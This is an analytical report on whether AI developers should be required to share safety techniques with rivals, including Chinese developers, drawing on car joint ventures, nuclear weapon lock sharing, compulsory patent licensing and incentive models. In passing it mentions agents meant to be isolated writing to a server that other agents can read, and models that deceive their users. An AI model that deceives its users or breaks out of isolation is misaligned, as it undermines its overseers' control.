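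Choi and colleagues found signs that this happened. American firms did worse in industries where foreign-invested firms in China grew more. Each extra percentage point of that growth was associated with 0.11 percentage points less sales growth for an American firm between 1999 and 2012. Employment, investment and research spending followed the same pattern.

This measure includes wholly foreign-owned firms and investors from every country, so it does not isolate American joint ventures. Foreign companies may also have invested most in industries where Chinese competition was about to grow anyway. Choi and colleagues therefore used variation in Korean and Japanese investment in India and changes in China's investment rules, both of which should have little to do with American firms' prospects. Both gave larger effects.

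They then built a model of the two economies in which each industry has a leading firm and smaller competitors. In the model, a ban on American joint ventures in China from 1999 would have raised American welfare by the equivalent of 1.2% more consumption every year. The leading firms' profits would have fallen by 22%, while smaller competitors' profits would have risen by 4.9% and real wages by 2.9%. The ban helps only because the leading firms ignore the harm their ventures do to others. If they had to compensate their domestic competitors, they would form far fewer ventures, and banning those would make Americans worse off.

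The result also depends on the size of the technology gap. Choi and Shin report that a ban that began in 2025 would have lowered American welfare by 0.7%, because Chinese firms had by then caught up and had less to learn. But the model has only two countries, so American companies are China's only source of foreign technology. In practice, a Chinese company that lost an American partner might have found a Japanese one. The model also leaves out national security.

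In AI, developers that ignore the harm to other companies at home will tend to share too much capability, just as developers that ignore the public benefit of safety techniques will tend to share too few of them. Neither argument is enough to decide what to do with techniques such as RLHF, because sharing them would both benefit the public and harm other companies at home.

### China without the policy

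It is harder to say whether the policy was good for China as a whole. Ma and Zhang tried to find out by simulating a Chinese economy without it, and two versions of their work gave opposite answers on output. The earlier version is Ma and Zhang (2023), in *How do Multinational Firms Impact China’s Technology?*. The simulated changes were as follows:

| Version | Regions in the model | China's output without the policy | Technology owned by China without the policy |
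|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | China and the rest of the world | −2.9% | −27.3% |
| 2024 | 62 countries and regions | +10.4% | −37.3% |

In both the 2023 and 2024 models, the policy put much more technology into Chinese hands, but it also made foreign companies less willing to bring technology to China, since they expected to lose some of it. In the 2024 model, foreign companies used their ideas in China at only about 31% of full intensity. In that model, many more of them would have come without the policy, and their factories would have more than made up for the technology that Chinese firms would not have received. In the 2023 model, the factories would not have made up for that loss.

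Even in the 2024 version, Chinese incomes would have been only 1.2% higher without the policy, because the foreign companies would have sent much of the extra profit home. A government that cared mainly about owning technology could therefore have considered the policy a success even if it reduced output.

The figures for technology depend on how it is counted. The 2024 version treats every patent held by a joint venture as transferred to the Chinese side, although the foreign partner may have kept control of some of the knowledge behind it. The estimates differ less for a China without any foreign manufacturers or the knowledge that spread from them. The technology China owned would have been 36% lower in the 2023 version, 27% lower in the 2024 version, and 30% lower in the published article, *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2025).

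### From car factories to AI models

A joint venture puts the two companies' employees in the same factory for years, but a law on safety techniques might require a developer to send only documents or code. Engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek would then not work side by side, share suppliers or walk through each other's data centres, so knowledge would not spread through the main channels that Bai and colleagues identified. Much less knowledge would probably leak under such a law than through the car ventures.

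A Chinese developer that received a finished filter might also learn much less, as did the workers who assembled cars from kits. It could run the filter, but might not know how to repair it when someone found a way round it. The Chinese government responded to the kits by requiring research centres and local production, which made foreign and Chinese firms work more closely together. A safety law could likewise require the developer sharing the filter to send engineers with the code. But engineers who spent six months fitting a filter to a Chinese model would see how the recipient trained its models, and might well advise on that too.

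The experience with joint ventures therefore suggests that a government should limit contact between staff as carefully as it defines the techniques they may share. Even if the rules permit sharing filters and forbid sharing training methods, engineers who meet to work on a filter may still talk about training. The government could keep visits short or send people who know the filter well but have never worked on training, though either measure would make the help somewhat less useful.

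The pace of learning in the Chinese car industry is a poor guide to how fast AI techniques would spread. Chinese carmakers took years to pick up their partners' strengths, partly because they began with almost no experience of making passenger cars. Leading Chinese AI developers are at most months behind the frontier and already have skilled engineers. Code can also be copied exactly, so a recipient could pass a filter on to every other developer in the country in an afternoon. Rapid spread would mostly be welcome for a safety technique, but any capability knowledge that came with it would spread just as fast.

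The bargain differs as well. Foreign carmakers got access to a huge market and could walk away if they disliked the terms. An American developer such as Anthropic, which refuses to serve Chinese companies, would get no new customers in return for its techniques. Its own government would also compel it to share, which is closer to compulsory licensing, where a government lets others use a patent without the owner's consent. The carmakers' willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would cooperate, but their caution about which technology to bring is more relevant. If companies held back technology even when they got a market in return, a developer that gets nothing has at least as much reason to hand over the oldest version that satisfies the law.

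None of these studies measured the kind of safety that matters for AI. J.D. Power's surveys covered faulty brakes, but a driver notices a faulty brake and may buy a different car next time. Someone who uses an AI model to write emails will never find out that it would also have helped a stranger make a pathogen. Chinese carmakers had a strong reason to copy better engines because buyers wanted them, but AI developers would have much less reason to adopt a weapons filter because it wins few customers.

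## When nuclear rivals shared safety technology, and when they refused

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than cars for the proposed AI law. Several times since 1960, the US government has considered helping another nuclear power protect its weapons against accidents, theft and unauthorised use without making them more powerful, and it has helped in some cases and refused in others.

The best-known technology in these cases is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. A higher authority keeps the code, so neither a soldier guarding the weapon nor a thief can set it off alone. American officials wanted the locks partly because they were stationing weapons with NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, they feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire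 one.

A country also gains when its enemy has such locks. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, Americans would have died no matter how well the United States guarded its own weapons.

### Ding's theory

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States gave this kind of help to some countries and not to others partly because of how complex the technology was. A government can share a simple device by describing the general idea, because a competent engineer can work out the rest. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together closely, often for years.

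A state can advise a nuclear rival in one sentence to put locks on its weapons, without revealing anything about its own arsenal. Helping the rival design a security system is harder, because the state would have to inspect the rival's facilities, learn where the weapons are kept, and probably explain how its own system works.

When weapons specialists from rival states work closely together, the helping state's advice may reveal how its own weapons work, and the recipient's questions may reveal where its weapons are weak. Ding therefore expects rivals to share complex safety technology only when their specialists already know and trust one another well enough to manage that risk. He tests this theory on four cases.

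### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

The early locks were simple, and the Kennedy administration was willing to let the Soviet government know about them. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States seems to have acted on its own initiative, and the Soviet Union got the idea of the lock but not the hardware or the designs. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that officials later described American practice as sharing ideas but not technologies.

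It is easier to show that the Americans disclosed the idea of locks on nuclear weapons than that the disclosure made a difference. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to keep control of their officers, and might well have developed locks anyway.

### China, 1990–99

China first asked for help well before the period Ding studies. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. In 1982 Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought back a request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

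That reading was debatable. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping non-nuclear countries acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a weapon before 1967.

The subject came up again in 1994, when Hecker and four colleagues visited the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They had concluded that China relied more on careful procedures than on weapon design to prevent accidents. Their hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended including it in a new exchange between the two countries' laboratories.

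The State Department limited the exchange to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, reports in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that officials from six agencies oversaw the exchange. According to Sanger and Broad, the Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs because the technology might improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. Hecker adds that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

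The Americans did share methods with the Chinese for guarding and tracking nuclear material. In 1998, the two sides demonstrated a complete system at an institute in Beijing. The Chinese provided the equipment for measuring the material, and the Americans provided alarm sensors and software.

China also limited the exchange out of caution. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground vibrations from mining, which would help both countries tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. Prindle reports that the institute behind China's tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful past explosions had been. The worry was reasonable, since Agnew had taken rock samples home from the test site in 1982, and Los Alamos wanted them because the type of ground affects an explosion's vibrations.

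The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. The US government discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that spying had probably helped China's programme, but said scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* rejects the suggestion that the exchange was uncontrolled, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning.

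Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the exchange. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Civilian institutes continued to cooperate, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. By 2026 official cooperation on nuclear security had broken down, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that still brings experts from the two countries together.

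Hecker took part in these events, but he also campaigned for the exchange and wrote his account about 30 years later. Prindle, who wrote before the exchange collapsed, confirms how narrow it was. The account of why the Clinton administration refused PALs comes mostly from unnamed officials.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

The US government debated sharing PALs with Pakistan after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sanger and Broad describe the debate as mainly internal, rather than a response to a Pakistani request. Nuclear scientists wanted to share the locks because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists. State Department officials replied that sharing would break both the Nonproliferation Treaty and American law. The treaty was a bigger obstacle than it had been with China, because it recognises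 China as a nuclear power but not Pakistan.

The refusal was also political. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. Some officials later feared, as they had with China, that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that let Washington disable their weapons.

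The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million over six years on other protection for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, radiation detectors and training. Pakistan often refused to show where or how it used the equipment, because that would have revealed where the weapons were. A former official told the reporters that officials were never sure what they had really accomplished.

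Agnew thought the refusals made the world more dangerous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of the locks, and he included Iran.

This case also rests largely on unnamed officials, and The New York Times held the story for more than three years, partly at the administration's request. Rumours that Pakistan had received PALs began to surface in 2003, according to the Center for American Progress. Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, considered the question settled by the newspaper's report that Pakistan had not received them (*No PALs For Paks*, 2007).

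### Russia, 1994–2007

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials worried that Russia could no longer pay to protect its weapons, nuclear material and scientists. Hecker first visited Russia's equivalent of Los Alamos in 1992, and the laboratories began working together directly. In 1994 the two governments started a formal exchange on warhead safety and security.

The Americans gave money, equipment and advice on storing and monitoring nuclear material. Both governments also declassified some information about their warheads so that specialists could discuss safety, according to nuclear scientists cited by Sanger and Broad. Sanger, Broad and Hecker don't describe Russia receiving American PALs, so this case involves a different and much broader kind of help.

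Prindle stresses how much the Chinese exchange differed from the Russian programme. It had far less money, none of which went to China, and both sides had to contribute. Hecker says the methods also differed. Scientists in the Russian programme could start with basic physics, get to know one another, and then move on to sensitive subjects. He wanted to do the same in China, but officials restricted the subjects from the start, and his laboratory lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists it had come to know.

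### How well the theory fits

Ding's theory can account for all four outcomes:

| Case | Technology | Ties between specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Weak | Shared in outline |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Growing, then cut off | PALs refused |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | PALs refused |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

Four cases chosen by the theory's author are weak evidence. Coin tosses would predict all four outcomes correctly one time in 16, so a researcher who tried many factors could find one that fit by chance. The United States was also the helper every time, so the cases may reflect American law and politics more than the behavior of rivals in general.

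Political relations alone explain the outcomes badly. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. After September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid, mostly for fighting the Taliban, but still withheld the locks. The theory explains both cases better, although the law could also explain the refusal to Pakistan.

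Politics seems to have mattered more in the Chinese case than the theory allows. By 1994, scientists from American and Chinese weapons laboratories had been visiting one another for more than a decade, and both sides wanted to discuss weapons safety. Officials then narrowed the exchange, and the Cox report ended it. If the scientists' ties were too weak for sharing complex technology, that was partly because their governments had kept them weak. The attempt to restart the exchange failed over two conditions in a letter, both unrelated to the complexity of the locks.

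US officials seem to have decided what to share by how close the help would bring a foreigner to the design of a warhead, so complexity may also be the wrong measure. The US government approved of Chinese and American specialists working together to set up a system for tracking nuclear material, even though such systems are complicated. It refused to share PALs, which are locks built into the weapon itself. Pakistan likewise received fences and detectors but no PALs.

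Hecker's account suggests another explanation: how much the recipient had to learn. Before testing stopped, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Americans could talk to Russians as equals, but expected the Chinese to gain more from any conversation than they would themselves.

He thinks the Chinese were less interested in particular designs than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research. He argues that knowledge of how to run a laboratory can stay useful after information about a design has gone out of date. Officials can ban a topic from a meeting much more easily than they can stop visitors from noticing how their hosts work.

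China got help elsewhere despite the refusal. Its weapons scientists had been working with Russian ones since about 1992, mostly on the science behind the weapons, and Hecker's group suspected by 1994 that Russia had helped with PALs. The United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme, which has since become one of the most advanced in the world.

### Safer weapons may be easier to use

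A common objection to this kind of help is that making a weapon safer also makes it more usable. Kennedy's decisions support this objection. He was worried about the security of American weapons in Europe and stopped sending them to NATO allies until there were plans to fit PALs, according to the National Security Archive. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse but also removed a reason to keep weapons at home. Whether the total risk fell depends on how many more weapons the United States sent abroad because it had the locks, a trade-off that formal models of sharing are meant to capture.

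China's last nuclear tests show how hard it can be to make a weapon safer without also making it more capable. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without telling their visitors, they carried out a test that brought China closer to putting several warheads on one missile. Hecker takes this from a 2025 history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the last series of tests led to warheads that were safer, lighter and smaller. An American who helped make those warheads safer might have found it hard to avoid helping to make them lighter and smaller too.

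The objection is weaker for a lock than for a better warhead. A lock stops people from using a weapon without their leaders' permission, but doesn't help leaders who want to use it. However, leaders who trust their locks may keep more weapons ready to fire.

### Governments shared what they controlled

In all four cases, a government decided whether to share knowledge it controlled, and none forced a private company to share. American weapons laboratories work for the Energy Department, and their scientists lost no customers if a Chinese or Russian weapon became safer. Several of these scientists wanted to share more than their government allowed. If a government required AI developers to share safety techniques, it would be the one that wanted to share, and the companies would have reasons to hold back.

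Private companies were involved in the Chinese case, but the government punished them for sharing. The Cox committee began by investigating two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, which used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. Investigators believed that China had learned from Loral how to make its rockets more reliable, and that this could help improve its missiles too. Loral later paid a $14 million fine and Hughes paid $32 million. An AI company ordered to help a Chinese developer make its agents more reliable would want a clear promise that a later administration would not punish it for doing so.

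### Which AI methods resemble the early locks?

The AI safety techniques most like the early PALs are those a competent developer can use after hearing a sentence or two. One example, from OpenAI's experience in July 2026, is that agents meant to be isolated should not be able to write to a server that other agents can read. An engineer in Shanghai could act on that advice without meeting anyone from OpenAI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the PAL case, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting.

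Alignment training is more like the help given to Russia. To find out why a model deceives its users, an outside specialist would probably need to see how the developer trained it, what data the developer used, and where else the model fails. The specialist would learn a great deal about the recipient's model, and the recipient would learn how the specialist's company approaches such problems. The same difficulty arises when engineers have to fit oversight systems for agents to a company's internal network.

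A finished misuse filter falls somewhere in between. Because it runs separately from the model, the two companies' engineers may not need to meet. But a Chinese developer might suspect a hidden kill switch, as Pakistan did. The developer could check more easily if it received the source code, or it could avoid the problem by taking only the idea and building its own filter.

American scientists found another way to limit what they revealed when they advised France on its warheads from the early 1970s. Under a system called "negative guidance", or "20 questions", the French described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. An AI developer could do the same for a rival's plan to seal off a test environment. The developer would not have to describe its own system, but its answers could together reveal a lot, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick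 out one possibility from about a million. The rival would also have to describe its plans, which the French could do more comfortably because the Americans were allies.

Techniques can move from the simple group to the complex one as they mature. The PALs of 1962 were easy to describe, but later ones were harder to separate from the weapons they protected. RLHF has changed in a similar way. The basic method has been public since 2017, but a frontier developer's current version probably includes years of unpublished adjustments. A government that wants to share a safety technique may therefore find it easiest to do so early, when there is little to share beyond the basic idea, but at that stage nobody knows how well the technique works.

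Requiring developers to share safety techniques would add little for simple ideas, since developers can publish them and capable rivals can work out the details. A requirement would matter more for complex techniques, but sharing those depends on the kind of cooperation that American and Russian scientists entered willingly. A court can order a company to hand over its code, but it would struggle to make the company's engineers explain everything they know.

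## What a requirement would do to developers' incentives

The American and Russian weapons scientists shared work they had already done. A transfer requirement would also cover techniques nobody has developed yet, and companies would decide whether to work on them knowing competitors would get the results. A developer that disliked the rule could do less safety research, label it as something else, hand over a method without the know-how to use it, or avoid discoveries it would have to share.

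### When sharing makes research unprofitable

Suppose a safety technique costs a developer $10 million to develop and returns $14 million. Of that return, $8 million comes from having a better product, and $6 million from being safer than competitors, which wins customers. The technique is worth $40 million to society if every developer uses it and, say, $20 million if only one does. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are:

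| Rule | Developer's return | Developer's profit | Does the work happen? | Society's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 14 | 4 | Yes | 10 |
| Compulsory sharing | 8 | −2 | No | 0 |
| Compulsory sharing with a payment of 3 | 11 | 1 | Yes | 30 |

Compulsory sharing removes the developer's advantage over competitors, so the developer would lose $2 million on the safety technique and does not start work on it. A $3 million payment would make the work profitable again, and it would not reduce society's total gain because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer.

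The right payment would be hard for the government to set. If the same engineers could make a profit of $2 million on a capability project, the government would have to pay more than $4 million to keep them working on safety. Only the developer knows roughly how much it gains from being safer than its competitors, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A flat payment would also go to techniques that would be profitable without it. If only $2 million of the $14 million came from the advantage over competitors, the developer would still make a profit after sharing.

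The result reverses if the developer gains mainly from fewer accidents across the industry. Suppose the $14 million consists of $4 million from a better product, $1 million from being safer than competitors, and $9 million from a lower risk of a disaster that would frighten everyone's customers. If competitors use the technique too, the developer loses the $1 million, but disasters become rarer still, and the $9 million might rise to $15 million. Sharing then raises the return from $14 million to $19 million.

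A developer in that position would share without being told to, so a requirement would add little. But each company would still rather let a competitor spend the $10 million and then receive the technique free. An agreement to split the cost would suit this case better than a duty to share.

It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, racing creates more catastrophe risk than a common rule on speed would, and competition for the prize explains 44% or 65% of the extra risk, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. But Gan chose the strength of the competition to produce an assumed racing speed, so these figures don't measure what real companies care about.

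In the same model, companies slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none of them can get ahead. The proposed law would keep those findings secret, so companies would still compete to get ahead. Gan accepts that publication in practice falls short of this ideal, partly because it also helps foreign rivals.

### German chemists after the First World War

The best evidence on how inventors respond to forced sharing comes from compulsory patent licensing. In November 1918, the US Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act to confiscate all enemy-owned American patents. The government then licensed many of them to American firms. German firms had received 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910.

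Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 727 chemical patents that American firms licensed between 1919 and 1926. Using nearly 129,000 patents from 1875 to 1939, they compared 336 narrow technical fields with at least one of these patents to about 6,900 related fields with none. Licensing increased American invention by about 20%. The effect became clear only in 1927 and was strongest in the 1930s. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no similar increase, so the licensed fields were probably not just growing faster for everyone.

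That study shows what happened to the recipients, while *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examines the inventors who had lost control of their patents. It covers 79,591 chemical patents granted in Germany from applications made between 1900 and 1930, in 212 fields, 101 of which included a patent that Americans had licensed. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in the licensed fields than the trend elsewhere would predict, an increase of 28%. The published version, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), reports the same figure.

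Some of the new patents may have been low-value ones that companies filed to obstruct competitors. The increase was 17% among patents that owners renewed for at least five years. The 50 firms whose patents Americans had licensed increased their patenting in those fields by 91% relative to other German firms. That figure falls to 35% if the count stops in 1924, before the largest firms combined into the cartel IG Farben.

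Baten and colleagues think competition explains the increase. American firms and new German ones entered the licensed fields, and the established firms had to invent more to stay ahead. The effect seems to have been largest where a few firms had dominated, though those estimates are imprecise. Frontier AI is also concentrated, so a leading developer that had to share one safety technique might work harder on the next.

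However, in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patents fell from about 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues attribute this to excess capacity left over from the war. Another reason for caution is that the firms lost only their American patents and kept the ones they held in Germany.

Most importantly, everyone saw the confiscation as a one-off. The German firms had already paid for the research and had little reason to think the US government would take their next inventions. Baten and colleagues warn that firms may invest less if they expect repeated licensing, and conclude that the policy works if governments can credibly reserve it for emergencies. A transfer requirement would be permanent, so a developer would account for it before spending the $10 million.

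### The Bell decree

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and later patents for a reasonable fee. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical class that inventors had cited equally often. From 1955 to 1960, other companies' new patents cited Bell's 17% more often than they would have without the settlement. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and 6% among the remaining companies.

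The whole increase came from outside telecommunications, as the published version of the study (2020) confirms. Bell still owned the telephone companies that bought most of the equipment, so a free patent was of little use to a competing manufacturer, and Bell gave up little in its main market. OpenAI would give up more if it had to share a technique with Anthropic, which sells similar products to the same customers.

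Bell kept up its own research. AT&T, its parent company, kept research spending at about 0.5% of revenue, and Bell produced only slightly fewer patents than the trend at other companies would predict. But the decree barred Bell from other industries, so it shifted its research toward telecommunications.

Watzinger and colleagues say Bell had little incentive to cut research because regulators set its profits as a rate of return and it could still charge for new patents. An AI developer has no guaranteed return, and a law that made it share future techniques without payment would also deny it the kind of licensing income that Bell kept.

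Theoretical work by Acemoglu and Akcigit, which Watzinger and colleagues discuss, suggests that broader licensing has two opposing effects. Companies that are behind catch up, and closer competition makes everyone do more research. But leaders keep their advantage for less time, which makes getting ahead less valuable. The Bell decree mostly avoided the second effect because Bell was not active in the industries that gained. Requiring all frontier developers to share all their future safety techniques would produce both effects.

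### Patents are already public

These studies are an imperfect guide because patents are already public. An inventor gives up secrecy in exchange for a temporary right to stop others from using the invention, and a compulsory licence removes that right without disclosing anything new. American chemists, for example, could already read German dye patents before the war.

Developers protect an unpublished safety technique by keeping it secret. A government can stop granting a patent licence it regrets, but it cannot reverse the disclosure once a competitor learns how a filter works. A developer would therefore probably lose more by sharing a secret method than Bell lost by licensing a patent. Recipients might also gain more, because a secret method, unlike a patent, is not already public.

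Secrecy also makes a duty to share easier to avoid. Officials had a numbered list of Bell's patents, but regulators would have to rely on an AI developer to tell them which techniques it had.

Bell only had to give free licenses to patents published before January 24, 1956. From the first half of 1955, its pending patents became less likely to be published than comparable applications from other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was delaying publication past the cut-off so that it could charge for licenses.

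### Calling safety research something else

An AI developer could avoid the requirement by relabeling a method. RLHF began as alignment work and became a way to make products more useful, so a company could honestly describe an improvement to it as either safety or capability research. If only safety techniques must be shared, the company will call the improvement capability research.

In the example, a developer that relabels its technique keeps the full $14 million return and makes a $4 million profit, compared with $1 million if it shares the technique and takes the payment. To make sharing more attractive, the government would have to check the labels or pay more than $6 million, the full value of the developer's advantage over competitors.

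Relabelling a technique does less harm than abandoning the work, because the developer still uses the technique and society gains the same $10 million as it would with no requirement. The greater danger is that a requirement would discourage voluntary sharing. A company that publishes a method as alignment research has admitted that the requirement covers that method, so its lawyers might prefer that the company publish nothing. The company might also move safety researchers into product teams, where fewer of their methods would look like safety techniques.

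If sharing brings a payment or good publicity, developers have the opposite incentive. A developer could take a method that makes all its training more stable, argue that stable training makes models more predictable, and claim the $3 million. It would be most willing to do this with an old method that its domestic competitors already had. But a less advanced foreign developer might still learn from it, and the law would then have spread the kind of knowledge it was meant to withhold.

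### The letter of a method

A developer can also comply fully and still reveal very little. For example, the German firm BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, described the equipment, temperatures and pressures in detail but left out the particulars of the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process, according to Moser and Voena. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and all of its production machinery, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the German supervisors were in jail or had left the country.

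Ordinary commercial caution was enough to make BASF leave the catalysts out of its patents, before anyone had threatened to license those patents. An AI developer under a transfer requirement would have a stronger motive to withhold details. It could hand over the code for a misuse filter but keep back its records of the jailbreaks that defeated earlier versions, so the recipient would have a working filter without knowing where it was weak.

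Bell did the opposite with the transistor, its most important invention. In 1952, while the antitrust case was still open, it invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a visit to its transistor factory. Thirty of the companies then paid $25,000 each in advance for a licence. Citations to the transistor patents and related ones rose by about 52%, though Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the size of this increase at face value. The effect did not grow much when the licences became free in 1956, so price seems to have mattered less than access.

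The course may have been part of the reason, but the study cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the licences. After the 1956 decree, foreign companies could use Bell's patents free but got no technical assistance, and the effect on them was smaller. Bell had a motive to teach well because it wanted to appease the government during the lawsuit. An AI developer would need a motive too, which the government could provide by, for example, holding back part of the payment until the recipient's filter worked about as well as the original. But good teaching requires contact between staff, and much of the unplanned learning in China's joint ventures happened through such contact.

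### Discoveries a developer would rather not make

If a legal duty begins when a company discovers something, the company has a reason not to look for it. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, which would trigger duties costing $10 million. The test then has an expected legal cost of $2 million. If the developer values the information at only $1 million, it will skip the test and release the model knowing less about it.

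The same reasoning applies to techniques. A team that has improved its alignment training through dozens of small adjustments might never write them up as a method, because a regulator can more easily demand a written method. That would also make the work harder for new employees to learn. A law can require tests, as the EU's code of practice does for its signatories, but the company still has a good deal of control over how thoroughly it tests.

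### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer may also stay silent about a danger it has already found, because a warning can reveal how advanced its models are. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. (This is a different Ding from the political scientist who studied nuclear locks.)

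The model has two laboratories and a group of defenders, such as the companies that maintain vulnerable software. The first laboratory may find proof that its AI model is dangerous, and only it knows whether its research is advanced. It can publish a warning or stay silent. If it publishes, the defenders take precautions, which lowers the risk of an accident. The rival laboratory then decides whether to keep to its schedule or raise the risk by speeding up.

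The warning proves the danger and says nothing directly about progress. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival treats a warning as a hint that it is falling behind. The first laboratory publishes if

cost of reporting ≤ benefit of reporting − (loss if the rival speeds up × probability that it does)

An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead, so it loses more when the rival speeds up. In Ding's numerical example, the benefit of reporting a danger is 4, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The loss when it does is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other. An advanced laboratory will therefore report only if the burden of reporting is no more than 4 − 3 × 0.61, or about 2.2, while the limit for another laboratory is about 3.4. If the burden is 3, the advanced laboratory stays silent about a danger that the other would report.

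The rival knows this and gives the hint less weight. In the example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, but only 60% of those that publish a warning are. At 60%, the rival gains nothing on average by speeding up, so it speeds up only some of the time. If it always did, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent, and speeding up after a warning would no longer be worthwhile.

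Warnings can still make everyone safer. In the example, the defenders' precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. A warning lowers the risk on average if the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory pays to report and may lose part of its lead, so it warns others only when the benefit of the precautions outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

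A subsidy breaks that link, because a laboratory may then publish for the money. The example gives these results:

| Subsidy per warning | Projects that lead to a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 2.6% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

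A small subsidy helps because the laboratory ignores the harm that an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. A larger subsidy leads more of the advanced laboratories to publish. The rival then speeds up after more of the warnings, which deters enough advanced laboratories from publishing to keep their share of the publishing laboratories at about 60%. When the subsidy exceeds about 1.7, the extra racing reduces safety by more than the extra warnings improve it. If the laboratory itself has enough to lose from an accident, the best subsidy is zero.

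Compulsory publication would do worse than any subsidy in the table. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always speed up. Each warning would raise the risk by 1 point on balance. Since 20% of projects in the example produce a dangerous finding, the overall risk would rise by 0.2 points.

The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 points to 0.159 if the laboratory can also warn defenders privately, with a subsidy of 3.25 for either kind of report. Private reports reach fewer defenders and lower the risk by only 2 points each. But some advanced laboratories use them, and the rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

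Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and the effects are small compared with a starting accident risk of 3.6%. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, the rival might give up on hearing of it. Some evidence suggests that companies react to hints about competitors' progress. For example, OpenAI says it began work on a famous mathematical problem about fluids within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

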